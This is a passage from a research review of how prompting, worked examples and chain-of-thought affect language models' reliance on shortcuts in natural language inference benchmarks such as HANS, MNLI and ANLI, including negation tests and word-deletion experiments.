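Rates of 0% and 100% cause a different problem because z is infinite there. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a common remedy, a log-linear correction that adds half an answer to the count and one item to the total. The corrected sensitivity then depends on the number of test items. For example, GPT-4 made no false alarms on Shortcut Suite's lexical overlap items under direct prompting, and its corrected sensitivity is 4.5 if there were 150 items per label and 5.2 if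 there were 1,500. The sensitivities above for Mueller and colleagues' models include this correction.

Sensitivity estimates are also unstable when the underlying rates are near 0 or 1. In the first pair of rows for ChatGPT, sensitivity appears to rise from 0.4 to 0.9 with reasoning, but the 0.9 is based on a single false alarm among 100 items. With three false alarms, it would be 0.5.

Small samples make most individual changes in sensitivity uncertain. GPT-4's gain of 0.6 on the constituent items in Shortcut Suite has a margin of error of about 0.7, if each score comes from 150 items per label. Its 7-point gain in balanced accuracy is more certain, with a margin of about 4 points, but part of it reflects the change in criterion. On Mueller and colleagues' constituent items, only code-davinci-002's fall in sensitivity is clearly larger than its margin. All nine models moved in the same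 direction, which is better evidence, though they shared a prompt format and a small set of sentence templates.

The usual formula for *d'* also assumes that the evidence is equally spread for both kinds of item. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all three language models he tested on factual questions. When the spreads differ, *d'* can change even if only the threshold moves. A difference in spread within the range he found could account for the entire rise in Llama 2 13B's *d'* from −0.67 to −0.11. Checking this requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same model, but each HANS experiment provides only one pair per prompt.

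Finally, neither measure can correct for a model that reasons even in the direct condition. Ariel and colleagues tested a leading commercial model on competition math problems with its built-in reasoning switched off. Chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for only the final answer, but by 16.0 points over answers cut off after a few words. A similar effect could explain why GPT-4 stayed at 90.5% in Shortcut Suite.

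## How the examples and the content of the reasoning change the result

The results of the two main HANS studies differ most on constituent items, perhaps because their prompts differed. Mueller and colleagues used eight solved MNLI examples, and in the reasoning condition these taught the model to describe grammar. The main comparison in Shortcut Suite used no examples and did not specify the reasoning steps.

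### Solved examples from MNLI

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of examples alone by giving GPT-3.5-Turbo three kinds of direct prompt. One had no examples, one had three from MNLI, and one had three from the set under test, such as HANS lexical overlap pairs for the lexical overlap test.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct prompting (%) | No examples | MNLI examples | Examples from the tested set |
|---|---|---|---|
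| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |
| Entailment items, mean of the three | 65.2 | 93.8 | 83.4 |
| Balanced accuracy, mean of the three | 63.0 | 58.8 | 72.0 |

The MNLI examples lowered the model's accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailment items by 45 points. Most of this drop came from the model answering "entailment" more often, since accuracy on entailment items rose by 29 points and balanced accuracy fell by only 4.

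Examples from the tested set give higher balanced accuracy than no examples on all three heuristics. Part of that gain may come from familiar kinds of sentence, since each heuristic has only ten kinds and three examples could cover three of them. The examples do worse than none only on the non-entailment items of two heuristics. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such examples work less well than none, and that shortcuts from training therefore outweigh what a model learns from a prompt.

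A small set of examples usually fits more than one rule, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) shows that a model may learn the wrong one. In one task, models judged whether a bet was a good decision, and in every example the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost. Smaller models answered roughly at random when a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models could learn the accidental pattern, and then got these questions consistently wrong. Three ordinary MNLI pairs used as examples are similarly unlikely to rule out the overlap heuristic.

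*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested this with HANS, using examples in which a HANS cue predicted the label. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4. But for one type of sentence, examples that linked the cue to "non-entailment" made GPT-4 give the same answer every time.

The labels in the examples can also directly bias the model toward certain answers. Si and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 eight examples from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is an option such as "Cannot be determined". When all the examples were unanswerable questions with correct answers, the model got 99.9% of the unanswerable questions right and 13.2% of the answerable ones. When the examples instead gave stereotyped answers to unanswerable questions, the scores were 2.6% and 97.3%. With a balanced mixture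 of examples, they were 96.8% and 76.0%.

### Examples and reasoning together

Shortcut Suite tested all four combinations of examples and reasoning. The scores below are averages over its eight main models and the three HANS heuristics. In the last row, the three MNLI examples also included analyses written by GPT-4.

| Shortcut Suite (%) | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy |
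|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 76.7 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Direct, three examples | 88.8 | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 73.6 | 57.2 | 65.4 |
| Reasoning, three examples | 81.8 | 46.4 | 64.1 |

Adding MNLI examples lowered non-entailment accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and adding reasoning raised it by 5 to 7. Balanced accuracy varied by no more than 2 points. On average, the prompt changed how often the models answered "entailment" but hardly changed how well they distinguished entailment from non-entailment.

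Results for individual models did change. Under direct prompting with examples, ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS item. The MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's balanced accuracy, but reasoning recovered much of the loss, raising it from 59% to 69%. Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's balanced accuracy from 70% to 64%.

The examples account for part of the conflict over constituent items. Without examples, reasoning raised GPT-4's non-entailment accuracy on these items from 80% to 94%. With three MNLI examples, GPT-4 already scored 92% under direct prompting, and reasoning lowered this to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasoning raised balanced accuracy on constituent items in six of the eight models without examples, but in only four with them. With examples, the Shortcut Suite results are therefore closer to those of Mueller and colleagues, who found that reasoning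 lowered accuracy in every model.

GPT-4 scored 92% on constituent non-entailment items in one study and 49% in the other, both times with direct prompting and MNLI examples, so the presence of those examples cannot explain the gap. The studies differed in the number of examples and the wording of the question. Mueller and colleagues asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true", which should have discouraged a careless "yes" but evidently did not. Neither study tried the other's reasoning format.

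### Reasoning that lists what the sentences share

In one of Mueller and colleagues' hand-written examples, the premise is about regulations that will reduce emissions from power generation, and the hypothesis means nearly the same thing. The reasoning begins "Regulations is the agent of both sentences." It then describes "emissions" and "reduce" as each having the same role in both sentences, and ends with the answer "Yes".

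Each step names something the sentences have in common without explaining why this makes the hypothesis true. A model that copies the format will look for matches, which occur in every HANS pair, and will ignore words such as "if" that block the inference.

The paper also prints an output for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The lawyer advised the actor". The written analysis lists the lawyer as the subject of the first sentence and the actor as the subject of the second, and it attaches each verb to the wrong sentence. It still ends with "Yes", despite listing different subjects and verbs for the two sentences. Listing the subjects correctly would not have helped much, since the lawyer is the grammatical subject of both sentences. Only the form of the verb, or a statement of who gave the advice, shows the difference.

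More formal descriptions of meaning may have the same weakness. Min and colleagues suggest that models trained only on meaning diagrams may learn to match parts of the diagrams instead of words. The diagrams for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their parts, although the first sentence does not imply the second. This is a conjecture, and the paper is inconsistent about which label these models favored.

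Explanations could affect a model's answer through the examples it reads or through the explanation it writes before answering. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, separated these effects by changing whether the label or the explanation came first. When the label comes first, the model's own explanation can't influence it, but the explanations in the examples still can. They tested four models on 250 SNLI pairs, using up to 32 examples with human-written explanations.

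| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Labels only | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

Reading explanations did little harm to any model, but writing one before the label lowered text-davinci-001's score by almost 18 points. The same model's HANS non-entailment accuracy fell from 82% to 2% in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. That drop may therefore reflect a general difficulty with explaining first, as well as the content of the grammatical lists. Text-davinci-002 gained 6 points from explaining first, although its score varied by more than that between sets of examples.

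### Explanations written by people and by models

He et al. kept the examples the same and varied who wrote the explanations. They tested five models on eight adversarial sets, including HANS, PAWS and ANLI, with eight examples in each prompt and four random draws of examples. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations after seeing the correct label and one human-written explanation for each possible label. The table shows the results for HANS and PAWS.

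| Accuracy (%) | HANS, labels only | HANS, human | HANS, GPT-3.5 | PAWS, labels only | PAWS, human | PAWS, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 69.7 | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |

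GPT-3.5's explanations raised HANS accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The average gain across all eight adversarial sets ranged from 3.5 points for Llama 2 to 10 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human explanations lowered Zephyr's HANS score by 7 points, but that loss is uncertain because the standard deviation between draws was also about 7 points.

The PAWS gains are harder to interpret, because always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72% if the labels have the same proportions as in Bandel and colleagues' tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo could have gone from 43% to 54% just by giving that answer more often. HANS accuracy is less open to this problem because its labels are balanced, but He and colleagues do not report it separately for each label.

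He and colleagues attribute the weakness of the human explanations to copying. One explanation they gave GPT-3.5 as an example reads "The boy peers out of a window, so the boy looks out the window." It repeats the premise, adds "so" and repeats the hypothesis. On a set of negation items, they found that models given such examples often restated the test sentences instead of explaining them. On HANS, the same formula would produce something like "If the artist slept, the actor ran, so the artist slept."

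Adding model-generated explanations to the examples doesn't always improve accuracy. On HANS, Vicuna scored 74.5% with explanations from GPT-3.5, 67.4% with explanations from Llama 2 and 55.5% with its own. Compared with using labels alone, GPT-3.5's explanations raised the score by 5 points, while Vicuna's own lowered it by 14.

The length of the explanations also affected accuracy. When GPT-3.5 had no human explanations to imitate, it wrote longer ones, which lowered average accuracy by more than 2 points in three of the five models. Asking it for short explanations, which averaged 27 tokens, raised Mistral's average over all the test sets from 46% to 56% and Zephyr's from 58% to 62%. Human raters had mostly preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to those written by people, so human preference is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps a model.

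The extra text alone does not produce the gains. When He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each accompanied the wrong example, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no explanations on the sets they report.

An earlier experiment tailored its explanations to HANS, which gave them the best chance of helping. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote an explanation template for each of the 118 detailed templates behind the 30 kinds of sentence in HANS. These explanations address the word that decides the label, which a list of shared roles does not. For a premise beginning "if the psychologists ran", the explanation ends "we do not know whether the psychologists ran".

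They trained one BERT model on up to 16 examples per template to write such explanations, and another to predict the label from the two sentences and the explanation. The generated explanations lowered accuracy in every test, including tests with familiar words and templates. Replacing them with the correct explanations raised accuracy sharply.

The generated explanations were worded like the correct ones but missed their substance. When the test used unfamiliar nouns, 99% of BERT's explanations mentioned people or places that were in neither sentence. The explanation for one pair about chaplains and a singer described psychologists and a musician. The explanations also often left out "we do not know" where it belonged. That phrase appears only in explanations of non-entailment items, so the classifier could infer the label from the phrase alone, and the large gain from correct explanations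 is partly due to this shortcut.

### A reason for every label

A single explanation tends to support one answer from the start. In the more successful format that Honda and Oka tested, each example gave a reason for every possible label and then the correct label, and the model did the same for a new pair.

| Accuracy (%) | HANS, one reason | HANS, a reason per label | PAWS, one reason | PAWS, a reason per label |
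|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 88.9 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8 | 88.4 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.3 | 85.4 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.1 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 78.5 | 81.7 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

On HANS, this format forces a model to look for a reason the hypothesis might not follow, which listing matches does not require. But the gains are small for three of the models, and most PAWS scores are still no better than a model might get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

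An ANLI item shows the intended effect. The premise names an album's producer and states that the album got good reviews, and the hypothesis credits the reviews to the producer. With one explanation, GPT-4o treated the two facts as support for the claim and answered "entailment". When it had to argue for "neutral" as well, its output included the fact that the premise does not link the reviews to the producer, and it correctly answered "neutral".

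In a sample of ANLI items, the two formats led to different answers 42 times. The answer changed from "neutral" to another label in 24 of these cases and to "neutral" in 14, so the method does not simply make a model more cautious.

The examples were essential. Honda and Oka also tested GPT-4o without them, telling it only to think step by step and explore why each label could be correct. It often wrote general reasoning instead of a case for each label, and did no better on ANLI than with an ordinary step-by-step instruction. Sampling three ordinary explanations and taking the most common answer also scored about 1 to 2 points below the full method.

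The gains on adversarial sets came with lower scores on familiar data. On SNLI, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.8% with labels alone to 82.7%, and Phi-4 fell from 85.5% to 80.5%. With GPT-4o, the longer answers also made each question cost nearly five times as much as asking for only a label.

### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

A model can give a wrong label because its reasoning is bad or because its answer doesn't follow from good reasoning. Two faulty HANS analyses that Yuan and colleagues include show how hard it can be to tell these failures apart.

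The first concerns the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" and the hypothesis "The managers introduced the bankers." In the premise, the doctors introduced the bankers. The model rewrote this as "some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers". From this it inferred that the managers possibly did so, and therefore that the hypothesis was true. Even after the misreading, the model could have reached the correct label from its inference that the hypothesis was possible, because a hypothesis that is merely possible given the premise is neutral.

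The second has the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge knew the lawyer." The model listed "the judge knew the lawyer" among the facts it could infer from the premise and concluded that the hypothesis was true. Here the answer does follow from the reasoning, but the first step takes the shortcut by copying the hypothesis out of the premise.

Yuan and colleagues sort such errors into three types:

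- **Distraction:** irrelevant text draws the model away from the content. In one case, the phrase "red is red", repeated five times, led a model to overlook the sentence that came after it.
- **Disguised comprehension:** the model replaces the meaning of a sentence with a similar but different one, as with the doctors and managers.
- **Logical fallacy:** the model oversimplifies an inference, as with the judge and lawyer.

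They do not report how common each type is. The types also overlap, since the doctors example contains both a misreading and a bad inference.

To measure consistency on a larger scale, Yuan and colleagues used another NLI model to estimate the probability that one step of an explanation contradicts another, counting the answer as the last step. An explanation scores 1 if no pair of steps has a contradiction probability above one third, and 0 otherwise. Most models averaged below 50%, which they take to mean that over half of the models' responses contradict themselves.

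That reading is doubtful. GPT-4 got every lexical overlap non-entailment item right, yet only 11.3% of its explanations for them counted as consistent, compared with 35.3% on the entailment items for the same heuristic. All eight models showed a drop of this kind, probably because a good analysis of a non-entailment item restates two sentences that conflict. The judge scoring consistency may mark a sound explanation as contradictory because one step contains "The lawyer encouraged the actor" and another contains "The actor encouraged the lawyer." The faulty analysis of the example about the judge and the lawyer would probably pass, because it repeats the same claim throughout.

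Longer explanations also have more chances to fail. With *N* steps, the judge compares *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 10 pairs for five steps. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless pairs, independently, it would reject about 65% of harmless five-step explanations. The judge may also rely on the same shortcuts that the benchmark tests for. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro also share four identical consistency values in a row, which suggests clerical errors.

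Human evaluation produced very different results, though for another model and task. Ye and Durrett read the explanations that text-davinci-001 wrote after labeling SNLI pairs. They found that 98.8% of the explanations supported the model's label, but only 62.0% of the labels were correct. Explanations that support a model's labels can therefore be a poor guide to whether those labels are correct.

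Mueller and colleagues had models reason in a form that a program could check, so they didn't need a judge. In their question and tense tasks, the code-style reasoning stored each part of the sentence in a named variable. A model reasoned accurately if it stored the right words, and answered faithfully if its final sentence used what it had stored. If it stored "The salamanders" as the main subject but began its question with "Have the yaks", the answer was unfaithful.

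They compared the models using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared across models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the harder items and accuracy of the reasoning | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the harder items and faithfulness | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of the reasoning and faithfulness | 0.87 |

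The models that reasoned badly were also the ones that departed from their reasoning. Mueller and colleagues had expected weak models either to reason well and ignore the result or to reason badly and follow it. The correlations come from only ten models and do not establish causation. They are also not direct evidence about HANS, where the models reasoned in ordinary prose.

In a further test, replacing variable names such as "main_subject" with nonsense words lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy on question formation from 97% to 76%, and attaching the names to the wrong parts of the sentence lowered it from 98% to 83%. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 96% or 97% in both cases. Apparently, code-davinci-002 relied on what the grammatical terms mean, while GPT-4 could learn the procedure from the examples whatever the variables were called.

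Models may also benefit from reasoning text without following its argument. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports experiments that gave models written reasoning with its word order disrupted. The reasoning still helped when only small groups of neighboring words stayed intact, whereas much less disruption to the question itself did harm. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so relevant vocabulary alone did not explain the effect. If models use reasoning this way in language inference, an analysis that repeats "the artist slept" could push them toward "entailment" even if its argument supports a different answer.

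## Negation words and other cues in the hypothesis

The HANS heuristics depend on what the hypothesis shares with the premise. A model can also guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because crowd workers used words such as "not" and "nobody" mostly when writing contradictions. Researchers test for this mainly by using hypotheses whose wording points to the wrong label, or by deleting words needed for a genuine inference and measuring how much accuracy remains.

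### "And green is not red"

Shortcut Suite's negation set adds a true clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of ordinary MNLI pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The table shows the resulting losses of accuracy for the eight main models in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*

| Points lost on the negation set | Direct, no examples | Reasoning, no examples | Direct, three examples | Reasoning, three examples |
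|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 23 | 34 | 16 |
| Gemini-Pro | 23 | 8 | 32 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 23 | 23 | 17 |
| **Mean** | 12 | 11 | 16 | 12 |

Reasoning reduced the average accuracy loss by only 1 point without examples and by 4 points with them. The two strongest models, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, benefited most. Without examples, GPT-4's loss fell from 31 to 23 points, but about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, and its accuracy on the negation set rose by only 4 points. With three examples, its loss fell from 34 to 16 points, almost entirely because its accuracy on the negation set rose from 50% to 67%.

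By contrast, Llama 2 13B lost no accuracy under direct prompting without examples, but this doesn't show that it handled negation well. The model tended to answer "entailment" on ordinary pairs, and the added clause made it answer "contradiction" more often, which could have corrected as many errors as it caused.

It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to negation. In Naik and colleagues' original stress test, an odd clause with no negation word accounted for most of the loss. Shortcut Suite's position set allows a similar check, because it adds phrases such as "red is red" five times. With zero-shot reasoning and these phrases at the end of the hypothesis, seven of the eight models scored within 5 points of their negation score, so irrelevant text seems to explain most of their loss. The exception, GPT-4, scored 71% with the repeated phrases and 58% with the negation clause. That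 difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 12 points if the first score comes from about 75 items, as the percentages suggest. Five repeated phrases may also lower accuracy more than one irrelevant clause does, in which case the comparison understates the effect of negation.

The clause also mentions green and red, which the premise doesn't, so a model might answer "neutral" for that reason. That answer would be wrong, since adding a clause that is always true doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows, but it wouldn't show that the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. A rise in "contradiction" answers is better evidence of that shortcut, and Yuan and colleagues report one for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B under direct prompting. When they added negation clauses to a sentiment test, where the clauses have no bearing on the answer, the eight models lost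 only 1 to 8 points.

### Negation that affects the label

NaN-NLI, one of the datasets He and colleagues used, tests negation that affects meaning. For example, "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" entails "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had", even though the hypothesis contains "not".

| Accuracy on NaN-NLI (%) | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations |
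|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.0 | 58.6 | 62.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.5 | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |

All five models improved by 2 to 7 points when the prompt included GPT-3.5's explanations. Zephyr improved the least, and its gain is within the variation between random draws of examples. Human explanations helped less and lowered Zephyr's score. Given the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr imitated the human style and wrote that if none of them supported her, "then one of them did not support her". This repeats most of the words in the two sentences without saying that they conflict. When given GPT-3.5's explanations instead, Zephyr wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

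*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test that varies which part of a sentence a negation applies to. Negation can reverse an inference. For example, falling off a racehorse entails falling off a horse, but not falling off a horse entails not falling off a racehorse. A second negation that applies to the first reverses the inference again, while one elsewhere in the sentence has no effect. Each sentence pair has six versions. A model that ignores negation completely gets four of them right, while guessing between the two possible labels would get three right on average.

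| Accuracy of text-davinci-003 (%) | Four versions where ignoring negation works | One relevant negation | One relevant and one irrelevant negation | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct prompt, no examples | 77 | 66 | 47 | 70 |
| Reasoning, no examples | 86 | 52 | 46 | 73 |
| Best direct prompt, with examples | 93 | 51 | 40 | 77 |
| Reasoning, with examples | 96 | 69 | 43 | 82 |
| Ignoring negation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

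Reasoning gave the best overall score, but mostly through items that don't require attention to negation. On items with one relevant negation, it raised accuracy by 18 points with examples and lowered it by 14 points without them. On items that also had an irrelevant negation, text-davinci-003 did no better than guessing under any prompt. Its scores near 50% suggest that it took negation into account inconsistently. The paper compares it to a model that ignores negation, but such a model would score 0% on these items. The reasoning prompt differed from the others in its general instructions, so reasoning may not explain all the differences in accuracy.

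The same model did much better when it continued a short story instead of choosing a label. In one story, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning math, and his new school requires calculus. The model wrote suitable endings in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. Its trouble with the inference items therefore came partly from the task format.

Tests with negated multiple-choice questions suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on model size. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, split the task into answering the ordinary question and understanding the negation. As models grew, the first skill improved steadily, while the second stayed poor and then improved sharply. A medium-sized model can therefore do worse than a small one, because it gives the correct answer to the ordinary question despite the "not". Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in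 *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on negated questions at four sizes, from 1 to 540 billion parameters. With one solved example in the prompt, the largest model was not substantially better than the smallest. When the example included reasoning, accuracy rose with size.

Newer models still have trouble with negated questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the open models, the error was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. The researchers screened the questions for ambiguity,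 but the wording is odd, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The study did not compare written reasoning with direct answers, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would fix the problem.

A model that makes these errors may still have some way of handling negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes two competing processes inside open models. One combines "not" with the concept it applies to, such as "amphibian", while the other bypasses the negation and promotes associated words such as "frog". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differs greatly between sentences with the same meaning, depending on whether they use a negative prefix or the word "not".

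### Hypotheses with misleading wording

Negation is only one hypothesis-only cue, and He and colleagues tested such cues more broadly with two sets of hard pairs. One set contains SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The other contains MNLI pairs whose hypotheses include wording associated with a label other than the correct one. Arrows in the table point from results with label-only examples to results with examples that include GPT-3.5's explanations.

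| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | Hard SNLI pairs | Hard MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 → 61.8 | 58.2 → 59.2 | 23.0 → 47.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.1 → 74.2 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 48.4 → 65.6 |
| Vicuna 30B | 65.2 → 65.0 | 67.1 → 61.6 | 50.9 → 65.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3 → 74.2 | 67.6 → 70.6 | 48.5 → 55.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.9 → 75.5 | 64.0 → 76.9 | 51.2 → 75.5 |

If explanations reduce reliance on these cues, they should raise accuracy more on the hard SNLI pairs than on SNLI as a whole. This happened only with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other four models' scores on the two sets were already within about 2 points of each other when the examples had only labels, so explanations could do little to narrow the difference. Vicuna's loss on the hard pairs is uncertain because its scores varied widely depending on which examples were drawn.

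The gains on hard MNLI pairs are much larger, at 7 to 25 points. Mistral initially scored 23%, below the 33% or so expected from random guessing among three labels, and misleading cues may have pulled it that low. But the paper doesn't report scores for ordinary MNLI pairs, so some of these gains may reflect better performance on MNLI in general.

### Deleting the nouns

A model that still picks the right label after most of the meaningful words are deleted must be using something other than the sentences' meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran this test on eight large language models and on smaller models trained for the task, including RoBERTa. They removed all words of one class, such as nouns or verbs, from the premise and the hypothesis. Without nouns, a hypothesis such as "The tourists did not visit the museum" becomes "The did not visit the",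 which still contains the negation. In other conditions they shuffled the words, removed the premise, or kept only nouns and verbs.

They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retained:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) ÷ (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact sentences, s_pert is accuracy on the altered ones, and c is chance, which is one third when there are three labels. R is 100 if accuracy doesn't drop and 0 if it falls to chance. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 73.3% on pairs without nouns, so its R is 100 × (73.3 − 33.3) ÷ (90.8 − 33.3), or 70.

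Damaging the sentences also changed which answers the models preferred. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recentered each model's scores. For each type of damage, they subtracted each label's average score across all items from its score on every item, then chose the highest-scoring label. This removes a constant preference without using the correct labels. Recentering raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49, so roughly a third of the apparent loss came from the change in answer preference.

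The table shows R when the nouns are removed from both sentences and when the whole premise is removed. The figures for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 use raw accuracy.

| Above-chance performance retained (%) | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 27 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 39 | 30 |
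| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 32 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 17 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | – | – |

With nouns removed, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70%. Prompting the OLMo models with five solved examples that had no nouns did not help them more than ordinary examples did.

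Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between the datasets to shortcuts in MNLI, since ANLI's writers had to fool a strong model and so left fewer cues. But ANLI may also depend more on specific facts. With only the numerals deleted, the four open models retained at least 96% of their performance on MNLI, compared with 65% to 71% on ANLI. Deleting verbs produced a much smaller gap between the datasets than deleting nouns. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from which words matter in each dataset, whether or not those words are cues.

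Hypothesis-only cues also can't easily explain all the performance that the models kept on MNLI without nouns. With no premise, the models kept 17% to 39% of their performance, about a third to three fifths of what they kept without nouns. The rest probably came from the premise, perhaps from its remaining verbs and adjectives or from the words it shared with the hypothesis.

### Memorization as an explanation

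MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognize a damaged item it saw in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

In the first test, Qwen3.8-27B had to fill in a word hidden from each item. It recovered 43% to 70% of the words on sentence-pair tasks, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When only words that appeared nowhere else in the item were hidden, it recovered 29% on MNLI and 27% to 34% on the three rounds of ANLI.

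They then measured how much probability a model gave to the least likely tokens in each item, which tends to be higher for familiar text. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI were more familiar to OLMo 3 32B than MNLI was. Public training data used for OLMo's previous version may explain why. It contained 13-word sequences from over 70% of the premises in those two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, compared with 21% of MNLI premises. It contained only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. The model had probably seen much of ANLI's source text but few of the test items themselves.

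ANLI scores drop more than MNLI scores when words are missing, whereas the results above would predict a smaller drop if familiarity protected a model. Items with premises in the training data also lost about as much accuracy as other items. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically reliable difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and those differences went both ways. The search could have missed paraphrased copies, and most of the other models' training data is not public. In an earlier check, He and colleagues gave five older models the first part of each test item, and the models reproduced the rest exactly less than 0.001% of the time.

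The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called an item easy if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis labeled it correctly, and hard otherwise. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. It lost more on easy items when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never". OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The four models that the researchers accessed through an online service did not, and GPT-4o lost 9 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed.

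### New items that no model had seen

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items, for which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two models that were not in the test wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they received MNLI's original instructions and examples from its training data. For the cue-free style, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, including negation in contradictions. Volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items in the MNLI style, 148 in the cue-free style, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

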